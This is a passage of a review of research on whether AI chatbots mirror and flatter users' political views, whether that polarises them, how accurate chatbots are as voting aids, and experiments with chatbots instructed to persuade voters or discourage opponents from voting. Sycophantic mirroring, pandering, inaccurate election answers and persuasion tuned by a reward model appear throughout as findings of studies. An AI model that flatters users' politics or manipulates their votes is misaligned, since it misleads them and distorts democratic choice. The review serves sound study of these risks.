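Jain and colleagues did not test memory profiles on the political questions, because they had to keep the students' survey short. This is unfortunate, since the profiles had the largest effects on advice and resemble those that commercial assistants now build. A profile might increase mirroring if it includes an instruction to personalise, or reduce it if it omits the remarks that revealed the user's politics. The researchers also could not test the companies' own memory features. The Algorithms+Elections Project tested memory in ChatGPT and found only a slight tilt towards the user's party.

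Mirroring is much stronger when the user argues. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, in long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The characters discussed immigration, vaccines and elections in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. They never named their ideology but were told to win the chatbot over. The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. *AI Pandering* also reports that they recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

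The last finding is the most worrying because it involves more than a change in emphasis. The 60–90% figure is harder to interpret. One of the characters was a centrist who believed vaccines are broadly safe and American elections generally secure, and a chatbot that adopts that view may simply be reflecting the evidence. Also, most people who ask an assistant about immigration are not trying to persuade it.

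Together, the tests suggest that assistants mirror a user's politics more when they have clearer evidence of them. The effect is large when a system prompt states the user's politics or the user keeps arguing for them, and small or absent when the model has only two weeks of homework questions and recipes. If this is right, memory will matter most for people who already talk politics with their assistant.

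### Why a newspaper analysis found moderation instead

In March 2026 the journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in the Financial Times that chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions, towards views that are more moderate and closer to those of experts. His article, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite", used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

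James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a critical piece for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users who discussed political subjects with the main chatbots, and he told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on the survey data. He then calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of their initial opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

This rule makes moderation very likely. Suppose one user starts at 10 and another at 90 on a 100-point scale, a gap of 80. The gap afterwards depends on the chatbot's answers to each of them.

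| Chatbot's position with each user | Where the users end up | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 18 and 82 | 64 |
| 30 and 70 | 14 and 86 | 72 |
| 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 | 80 |
| 0 and 100 | 8 and 92 | 84 |

In the second row, the chatbot moves 20 points towards each user. A test like the Campinas one would record this as clear mirroring, but the users still end up closer together because the chatbot's answers are milder than their own opinions. The gap between users grows only when the chatbot is more extreme than they are. The Financial Times and Campinas results can therefore both be correct, because the Campinas test measures how far the chatbot moves when the user changes, while the Financial Times test measures whether the chatbot is more moderate than the user.

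The result also depends on the users' starting views. If two people start at 40 and 60 and get the same answers of 30 and 70, they end up at 38 and 62, so the gap between them grows from 20 to 24. The same chatbot would make extreme users more moderate and moderate users more extreme.

Averaging also rules out reinforcement. In the third row, both users hear their own opinion repeated and don't move. The naive users in the formal models would have become more certain, and experiments are needed to show whether real people do. Testing a chatbot's answers doesn't measure their effect on people, so Burn-Murdoch had to take the 20% weight from somewhere else. According to Rosen-Birch, he took it from a study of chatbots instructed to persuade, which doesn't measure how much people move when a chatbot is only answering a question.

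Rosen-Birch also makes a weaker objection, that the analysis ignores sycophancy. If the simulated users voiced their beliefs, any mirroring of those beliefs by the chatbots would already be in the answers that Burn-Murdoch averaged. The more serious problem is that the formula determines a simulated user's opinion after the conversation.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Some users ask an assistant directly whom to vote for. Testers can compare its answer with the results of online tools such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which Dutch voters have long used to match their views on a list of policy statements to the parties' positions. Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with these two tools.

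The chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Several other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025).

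These chatbots seem to have identified roughly which side a voter was on and then named the most prominent party on that side. A flattering chatbot would instead have told a Christian Democrat to vote Christian Democrat. Such crude guesswork could be polarising even without any tendency to please the user, because a voter slightly right of centre who followed the advice would end up voting for the far right.

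In the United States, most testing before the midterms of November 2026 checked factual accuracy. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reported that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

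Voter guides appear to be harder for chatbots to get right, because they have to cover candidates and local contests as well as deadlines. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 chatbot-written guides in which the error rate for basic information was as high as 48%. Chatbots also gave the state's official election website in less than half of the nearly 1,000 answers that the States United Democracy Center collected in late 2025 and early 2026.

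Accuracy has probably improved since the previous presidential election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models in 2024. A majority of the testers rated about half of all answers inaccurate, and one model produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. The two tests used different questions and standards, so the drop in inaccurate answers from about 50% to 13.9% is better evidence that accuracy improved than of how much it improved.

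NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots. When pushed, four of them listed candidates to vote for. Such a list could influence a vote more directly than a slanted explanation of tax policy. To find out whether the lists change to suit the user, a tester would have to ask for them while posing as several different voters in the same district.

Errors about deadlines have little to do with polarisation unless they affect one party's voters more than the other's. Testers can't detect such a difference if they never pose as particular kinds of user. Researchers at MIT have begun to study how answers vary between users, but they told Hsu in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

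### What the companies' own scores measure

AI companies also test their own models for political bias. Before each launch, Anthropic gives Claude prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and scores how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially it engages with them. A model that defends one position at length but gives the opposing one a single sentence scores poorly. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

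High scores of this kind are good evidence that Claude doesn't treat one side's requests with less care, but much weaker evidence about whether it mirrors users' views. If the roofer and the social worker each asked whether a higher top rate of tax is a good idea, an assistant could tell the roofer no and the social worker yes, in two equally long and thoughtful answers, and get an excellent score for equal depth and care. A grader also looking for impartiality might object to each answer for taking a side, but would have to compare the two conclusions to discover that they depended on the user.

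An assistant that mirrors every user's political views equally is, in a sense, perfectly even-handed, while one with a fixed, mild left-wing lean would score lower on even-handedness even though it doesn't mirror users at all.

OpenAI has its own framework. Soares and colleagues describe both companies' methods as scoring several aspects of bias in realistic conversations, with the aim that answers stay equally objective however the user frames the question. Such a test could detect mirroring if the framing revealed the user's politics and the scorer compared answers across framings. It would miss mirroring based on the assistant's memory of the user, unless the testers first put the user's politics into that memory.

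To detect that, researchers would need two accounts in the companion app, one with months of the roofer's chats and one with months of the social worker's, and would have to ask both the same question many times. The test has to run in the app because companies add instructions there that outside researchers bypass when they use the programming interface. Anthropic, for example, adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, so Claude may mirror users' views less there than in tests through the programming interface.

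## Experiments on whether agreeable assistants make views more extreme

Researchers have tested how an assistant's agreement affects its users by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them, argue with them or behave as usual, and comparing their views afterwards.

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early study from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, asked 115 people to look up a contested subject, such as universal health care, with either a conventional search engine or a chatbot. For each topic, both systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents, yet people asked the chatbot more one-sided questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, the questions became even more one-sided when the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion. Search chatbots have changed so much that these results are mostly of historical interest. But they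 suggest that users slant a conversation themselves through what they choose to ask, which later experiments have largely ignored.

### Chatbots told to validate or to challenge

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the person's view on gun control and another to question it. A third version had no instructions, and a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the chat (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

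*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot raised extremity, meaning how far a person's answer lies from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 points compared with the control group. A challenging chatbot lowered it by 2.28 points. Validation also made people 4.04 points more certain. If people on both sides of the gun debate moved outwards by 2.68 points, a 30-point gap between them would grow to about 35. That is a lot for one short conversation, though the validating chatbot was instructed to agree.

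The chatbot without instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann later summarised the paper as finding no effect of standard models, which is slightly too strong. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment could detect shifts of two or three points but might easily have missed a shift of one.

The second experiment, with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of a flattering chatbot picking facts that support the user from the effect of it praising the user's opinion. People who talked to a validating chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked to a challenging one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Praise mainly affected how much people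 enjoyed the conversation.

This agrees with Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, where the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments. A company could therefore remove the gushing tone that users complain about without changing the selection of information that polarises them. An assistant that mentions only the studies its user would like may polarise that user more than an effusive one that mentions them all, even if its own tone is dry.

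People also rated the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Like the naive users in the formal models, they seem to have taken the chatbots' agreement at face value.

In a British study, *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), people researched subjects such as immigration and climate change. In one part of the study, with 1,711 participants, some used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to support whatever the user already believed. Their political beliefs changed no more than those of people using an ordinary GPT-4o.

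The measures could easily have missed polarisation, though. The researchers compared average agreement with progressive and conservative statements, so if left-wing users moved left and right-wing users moved right, the shifts would have largely cancelled out. Their separate measure of extremism counted only people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it missed anyone who went from mild to strong support. The study is better evidence about knowledge. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell about as much with the flattering chatbot as with the ordinary one, and an ordinary chatbot did as well as an internet search.

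### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether advice from an ordinary, mildly flattering assistant pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. Each of their 1,510 American participants made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and shares, and how much tax an imaginary person owes. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30 decisions.

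Participants first read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary assistant, or talk to one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each participant went through all three conditions, on different decisions. The chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. A suggested opening message, which participants could edit, stated their leaning, so the assistant rarely had to infer it.

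The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 decisions. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were closer together after a chat than without one.

| Condition | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides' final choices (SD) |
|---|---|---|
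| No chat | None given | 1.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 |
| Extra-flattering assistant | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, and both sides moved towards each other by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. Ten of these results passed a lenient test of statistical significance, compared with about three in 30 expected by chance alone. By the same test, the gap widened in only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

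Extra flattery removed nearly all of the narrowing but did not leave people further apart than they would have been without any chat. Sycophancy therefore does push views apart, but something else in this experiment had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

Few specialists expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that the ordinary assistant would move people's choices further apart. The survey described sycophancy at length before asking for a forecast, which probably made some respondents more pessimistic. Most of the few who predicted convergence thought that obvious flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. That reason was wrong, because more flattery should then have brought choices closer together, and it did not.

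Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because the assistant gave people information. If 62% of an adviser's arguments support someone's view, 38% still support the other side, and some of those will be new to that person. On decisions with a correct answer, people who chatted with the ordinary assistant came 0.12 SD closer to it. Choices also converged more when the assistant stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. These links are only correlations, since what an assistant says depends partly on what the person types. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery.

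The three-minute wait, which gave people time to reconsider, is unlikely to explain why their choices converged. Comparison with the no-chat group can't rule this out, because that group decided immediately. But people with the extra-flattering assistant also chatted for about three minutes, and their choices barely converged. The delay could explain the result only if flattery had cancelled its effect almost exactly.

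The chats also made people more confident that they had chosen well, but not significantly more confident that their initial leaning had been right, which is the kind of confidence that matters for polarisation.

### How both results can be true

The two experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because one mostly tested a chatbot instructed to agree with users and the other mostly tested a chatbot that behaved close to the way it usually does.

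| | Rathje and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | A chat about pets | No chat |
| Subject | Four disputed political topics | 30 decisions, one of them about policy |
| Outcome | Reported attitude and certainty | Final decision, usually for money |
| Ordinary chatbot | No significant rise in extremity | Narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD |
| Chatbot told to agree | Raised extremity by 2.68 points | No significant change in the gap |

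In both experiments, chatbots instructed to agree left people further apart than ordinary chatbots did. The effects may be similar in size. If answers about gun control have an SD of 25 points, as in the earlier example, widening the gap by 5.4 points means widening it by 0.21 SD. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the extra flattery reduced convergence by 0.18 SD. The SD of 25 is a guess, so the match is rough, but it suggests that the results differ mainly in the effect of an ordinary assistant.

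The subject matter probably explains much of that. Only one of the 30 decisions involved giving an opinion on public policy, a hypothetical measure that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. That is not a long-running dispute between Democrats and Republicans. Some other decisions sound political but were games, such as paying 30 cents to vote alongside two computerised voters.

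People had formed their leanings on these decisions only a minute or two earlier, whereas they had held their views on guns or abortion for years and had heard most of the arguments, so an assistant could tell them less that was new. If information brings people's views closer together, an ordinary assistant should have less of this effect on familiar political questions. The null result from Rathje and colleagues fits this expectation. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

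The outcomes also differ in their personal consequences, which matters for elections. Someone who invests badly because an assistant flattered them loses money, which is a reason to take the 38% into account. Reporting a stronger opinion on a survey has no such consequence. Voting is closer to the survey, because one person's vote almost never changes what happens to that person. The attitude experiments are therefore a better guide to political behaviour than their reliance on survey answers might suggest, although they don't show whether the change lasts a week.

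None of these chatbots had a memory, which could matter a great deal. When Jain and colleagues tested five models on personal advice, memory profiles made three of them much more likely to side with the user. An assistant with such a profile might behave more like the extra-flattering version than the ordinary one. If so, Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence suggests it would stop bringing people together, which would be a smaller loss than the experts feared.

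### Whether people want to be flattered

Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently enjoyed validating chatbots more than challenging ones and were more likely to choose them. This is unsurprising, since few people would choose an assistant that only argues against their views on issues such as abortion. If users prefer flattery, companies have a reason to supply more of it, so today's reassuring results may not last.

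Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In their experiments with 2,405 people, flattering replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. Yet 13% more people said they would use the chatbot again when it flattered them than when it did not, according to Fortune (2026).

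Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more flattery than they already get. Participants rated the extra-flattering assistant 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later decision, though this difference could be due to chance. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points.

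These findings are consistent with each other if people like agreement only up to a point and current assistants are already near that point. To check how typical their ordinary assistant was, Conlon and Schwardmann sent its opening messages to 102 other models, including the ones behind the leading apps in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the assistant in the experiment, and sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024. The market does not seem to be moving towards more flattery, at least in a model's first reply to a stranger.

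That is weak evidence about politics in particular. A person who is irritated by flattery about an investment may welcome it about their views on immigration, and the political comparisons by Rathje and colleagues don't show whether people prefer a validating chatbot to an even-handed one.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Memory and repeated use go together in real life, so it is hard to tell which of them changes people. The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues separated them. Its 992 participants talked to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The assistant started afresh each day for one group, received summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and had a description of the person based on an intake survey for the third.

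Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the assistant and to rate it as more competent and useful, at about the same rate. A researcher who had followed only people with memory switched on would have attributed these changes to memory, when they came from repeated use.

Personalisation did have some effects of its own. In the memory group, the number of personal details people revealed rose by about 0.25 a day, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. They don't seem to have noticed, because their own ratings of how much they disclosed were no different. Participants in both personalised groups were also less inclined to follow the advice on the first day. At that point the memory group's assistant had instructions to personalise but nothing to remember, so this can't have been a reaction to being remembered. The instructions may have made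 its advice less welcome.

The trial bears on politics only indirectly. Its researchers set the topic each day, measured no political attitudes and did not test whether the assistant took the user's side. After the model sometimes escalated the emotional tone in a pilot, they instructed it not to. This may have removed one way long conversations make people angrier.

Its most relevant result is probably that people revealed more about their relationships. If memory leads people to reveal more about their politics too, an assistant could gradually gather the clear evidence of their views that it seems to need to mirror them. Whether memory has this effect is an open question.

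### Chatbots that reduce polarisation

Chatbots can also make views less extreme. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans, who knew they were talking to a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot argued against whichever of their views was most extreme across four topics, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Their opinions ended up less extreme than those of participants who had a pleasant chat about something non-political.

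The chatbot's counterarguments reduced issue polarisation whether its style was firm and direct or receptive. The receptive version, which acknowledged the person's points and asked questions while still disagreeing, reduced affective polarisation more. It left people warmer towards those who held the opposing view and more willing to talk to them.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, studied the role of a chatbot's apparent party. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write down their position on an issue they cared about, then assigned each to one of four chatbots. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the person's own party or the other party, and it either agreed or disagreed with the person's position. Party and agreement normally go together, since people expect their own side to agree with them and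 the other side to disagree.

The researchers compared every group with people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them, which is the closest of the four conditions to a flattering assistant. They measured affective polarisation as warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other, on a 100-point thermometer. Affective polarisation was 5.3 points lower among people whose chatbot came from the other party but agreed with them. These people also thought the two parties were 9.6 points closer together on the issue. A chatbot from people's own party that disagreed with them lowered affective polarisation by 3.1 points, but mainly because they felt colder towards their own party, which is not clearly healthier for a democracy.

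About a month later, nearly all of these effects had disappeared. People had enjoyed the agreeable chatbot from their own party the most and were most eager to repeat that conversation.

None of the four chatbots detectably changed how extreme people's own positions were. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found a difference of about 5 points between validation and challenge. Kim and colleagues' measure may explain the discrepancy. Participants rated how much they agreed with a summary of their own statement, which they had just checked and approved. Most presumably agreed strongly from the start, which left little room for an agreeable chatbot to push them further. The chats were also brief, with at most four exchanges.

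The experiment also had no group without a political chat, so we can't tell whether the agreeable fellow partisan made people more hostile or merely failed to make them less hostile. That comparison would be the most useful one for the debate about flattery.

Some depolarising effects may last longer. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that a chatbot told to persuade reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and that the effect was still there after a month. An earlier version of the paper reports that chatbots did about as well overall as paid humans or a fixed text, so it is doubtful that conversation was the main cause. *Beyond argumentation* describes a gentler method, in which the chatbot asks people to set out supporting arguments instead of arguing with them. In experiments with 5,000 participants, this moderated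 extreme positions on a gun measure related to mental health.

A chatbot that always argues against its user's position works much like one that mirrors it, but in the opposite direction. It has to learn what the user thinks and adjust to it, and it will tend to bring opposing groups closer together for much the same reason that a flattering chatbot pushes them apart. This is good evidence that the effect of personalisation depends on what the developer tells the assistant to do with what it learns about the user, but weaker evidence that such chatbots would help outside a study, where people can end the conversation.

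Agreement from a chatbot may even have a social benefit. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion with a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or stayed balanced. Those with an opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, while those with a supportive one used more agreeable language when they later talked to a human. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that people can become surer of an opinion without becoming nastier about it.

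### What a test of everyday political talk would need

None of these experiments followed people as they talked about politics over weeks or months with an assistant that remembered them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, shows that long trials are feasible. It included a three-week study with a representative American sample, but the study was about close relationships.

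A political version would randomly give people the same assistant with memory on or off, to separate the effect of memory from that of repeated use, as the DeepMind trial did. A third group without an assistant would show whether ordinary use brings people's views closer together, as it did in the 30 decisions. Besides extremity and certainty, the researchers would need to measure feelings towards the other party, which neither Rathje and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann report. They would also need to keep measuring after the trial, since most of the effects Kim and colleagues found were gone within about a month.

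The difficulty is recruiting enough people to detect a small effect. Suppose memory moves people's views by 2 points on a scale with an SD of 25, an effect of 0.08 SD. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect, or 16 ÷ 0.08² = 2,500. If everyone's views are also measured beforehand, and the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number falls to about 900.

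The estimate of 900 people per group assumes that everyone talks politics with the assistant. If participants use it as they like and only one in five ever raises the subject, the average effect shrinks to a fifth and the number needed grows 25-fold, to 22,500 per group. An AI company could run a trial of that size with its own users. University researchers would probably do better to recruit people who already discuss politics with an assistant, though the result would apply only to them.

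## Experiments on chatbots told to persuade voters

Experiments on steering have mostly tested overt persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a candidate or policy the researchers have chosen. Two sets of these experiments are especially large. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults to find out what makes a chatbot more persuasive.

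### Three elections and a ballot measure

The American experiment had 2,306 participants, recruited through two online survey platforms before the 2024 presidential election. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half chose the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate. Everyone explained their choice in their own words.

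The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. They gave the chatbot the participant's answers, let it search the web, and instructed it to be respectful and fact-based. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the same questions again.

People who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was about 3.8 points when they discussed policy and about 2 points when they discussed character. Lin and colleagues then ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, where the gaps were more than three times as large.

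| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (points) | Gap in stated vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

None of these three experiments had a control group without a persuasive chatbot, so each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. In Canada, the chatbot for Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the one for Pierre Poilievre moved people 5.2 points the other way. The gap of about 10 points is therefore about twice the effect of a single chatbot.

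The Massachusetts experiment involved 501 people and a November 2024 ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The control group's chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Among strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the proposal raised support by 14.8 points on a 100-point scale. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points. People in the middle talked to one chatbot or the other, and the two groups' support ended up 22.7 points apart. The groups were small. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

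Lin and colleagues suspect that opinions of the presidential candidates were harder to shift because Americans had already heard so much about them, especially Trump. The ballot measure result supports this, because American voters' opinions shifted a lot on a question they knew less about. If this explanation is right, chatbots would have the most influence in referendums, local contests and races between little-known candidates.

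### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

The chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among people who had favoured the other candidate. People who already supported the candidate the chatbot promoted could not increase their ratings much, since many had started near the top of the scale.

The American chatbots also had instructions to make their candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely. Participants did not know about this goal while they were chatting. The prompt included reasons not to vote, for example that one vote won't change the outcome and that abstaining can be a form of protest.

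Talking to their own candidate's chatbot slightly raised people's self-rated likelihood of voting, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Harris supporters. Most participants had already said they were 100% certain to vote, so the effect was concentrated among the rest. Chatbots told to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect on either side. This is mildly reassuring about voter suppression, although the chatbots were also trying to win these people over, and a chatbot that only discouraged voting might have more effect. In Canada, where the researchers dropped the instruction to discourage voting, neither side's chatbot clearly raised turnout intentions among its supporters overall.

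In the peer reviews that *Nature* published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one reviewer pointed out that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale would still vote the same way. The researchers replied with results from a separate question, which asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 after a conversation with his. In Canada and Poland, the shift was roughly 10 points among people who had not initially backed the chatbot's candidate. Some people did say they would switch, so the results aren't just small movements at the ends of the scale.

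Another reviewer asked for a correction for multiple testing, because a study that examines dozens of outcomes will find some effects by chance. The researchers resisted at first but then added it, and the main effects on candidate preference remained clearly statistically significant. The reviewer had also expected the correction to make the effects smaller, but, as the researchers pointed out, it changes our confidence that an effect exists, not the estimate of its size.

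### How much the facts mattered, and how many were true

The first version of the paper could show only which rhetorical strategies were correlated with persuasion. After the reviewers objected, the researchers used the Canadian and Polish experiments to test how persuasive the chatbot was without certain strategies.

Facts mattered most. When the chatbot had to argue without facts or evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The chatbot that argued for Karol Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. A Polish chatbot given only a bare instruction to persuade did about as well as one given the researchers' detailed advice on tone and technique, so a campaign would not need much skill in writing prompts.

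One reviewer thought the fact-free prompt crippled the chatbot, since a version of it also banned rationality and critical thinking. The examples the researchers then published suggest the reviewer had a point. In one, the chatbot describes Carney as a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and, a few lines later, as a skilled gardener. The chatbot may have been less persuasive partly because replies like these are tiresome to read, and not only because they lack evidence.

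Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. Lin and colleagues used another AI system, from the search company Perplexity, to check the chatbots' statements against the web and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one, although both were told to be fact-based. The gap was widest in the opening messages. The researchers then had 12 other models write opening messages for the same voters, and every model's pro-Trump messages were less accurate than its pro-Harris ones.

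Two checks support the scoring. On a set of news articles, Perplexity's ratings agreed with the average of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A politically balanced group of 801 Americans also tended to agree with its verdict on each of the 80 statements they saw, although they also read its reasoning, which may have swayed them.

The scores measure one-sidedness as well as factual error. The chatbot for Harris told someone that she supported Medicare for All, which she had dropped by 2024, and this plainly false statement scored 25. But passages praising Trump's integrity and Harris's transparency each scored 0, largely because they were one-sided. Another reviewer had asked whether claims like these can be fact-checked at all. An AI that penalises slanted descriptions will give low marks to whichever candidate's character is harder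 to defend with agreed facts.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the paper's reviewers, write in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That is true of the United States but too strong for Poland and Canada, where the gaps with the standard prompt were about 6 points and only about 2 points, respectively. If AI models generally tended to invent facts for the right, the gaps would probably have been more similar, so much of the American result may be specific to Trump and Harris.

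### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. British adults rated their agreement with a policy statement, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind in a particular direction, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across all the versions the researchers tested, the average effect was 9.4 points.

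GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more in a conversation than with a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 had an advantage of 52%. In the earlier *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their two studies covered controversial issues in the United States, so the setting may explain some of the disagreement. A difference of three points is also easy to miss without a very large sample.

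The British researchers then varied the model's size, its post-training and its prompt. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Among models that companies had already tuned for public release, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, presumably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. That difference, which the report attributes to OpenAI's changes in post-training, is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

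The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The simpler method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, barely helped. Using a reward model, a second language model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, worked much better. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had recorded how far people's views moved.

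Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a higher top rate of income tax, and the roofer objects that it would stop small firms from hiring. The chatbot drafts 12 different replies. The reward model uses the conversation so far and each draft to predict how strongly the roofer would support the tax after reading that draft. If the predictions range from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, the roofer sees only the reply that scored 48. The same thing happens at the next turn. All the improvement comes from choosing among the drafts, without any change to the chatbot itself.

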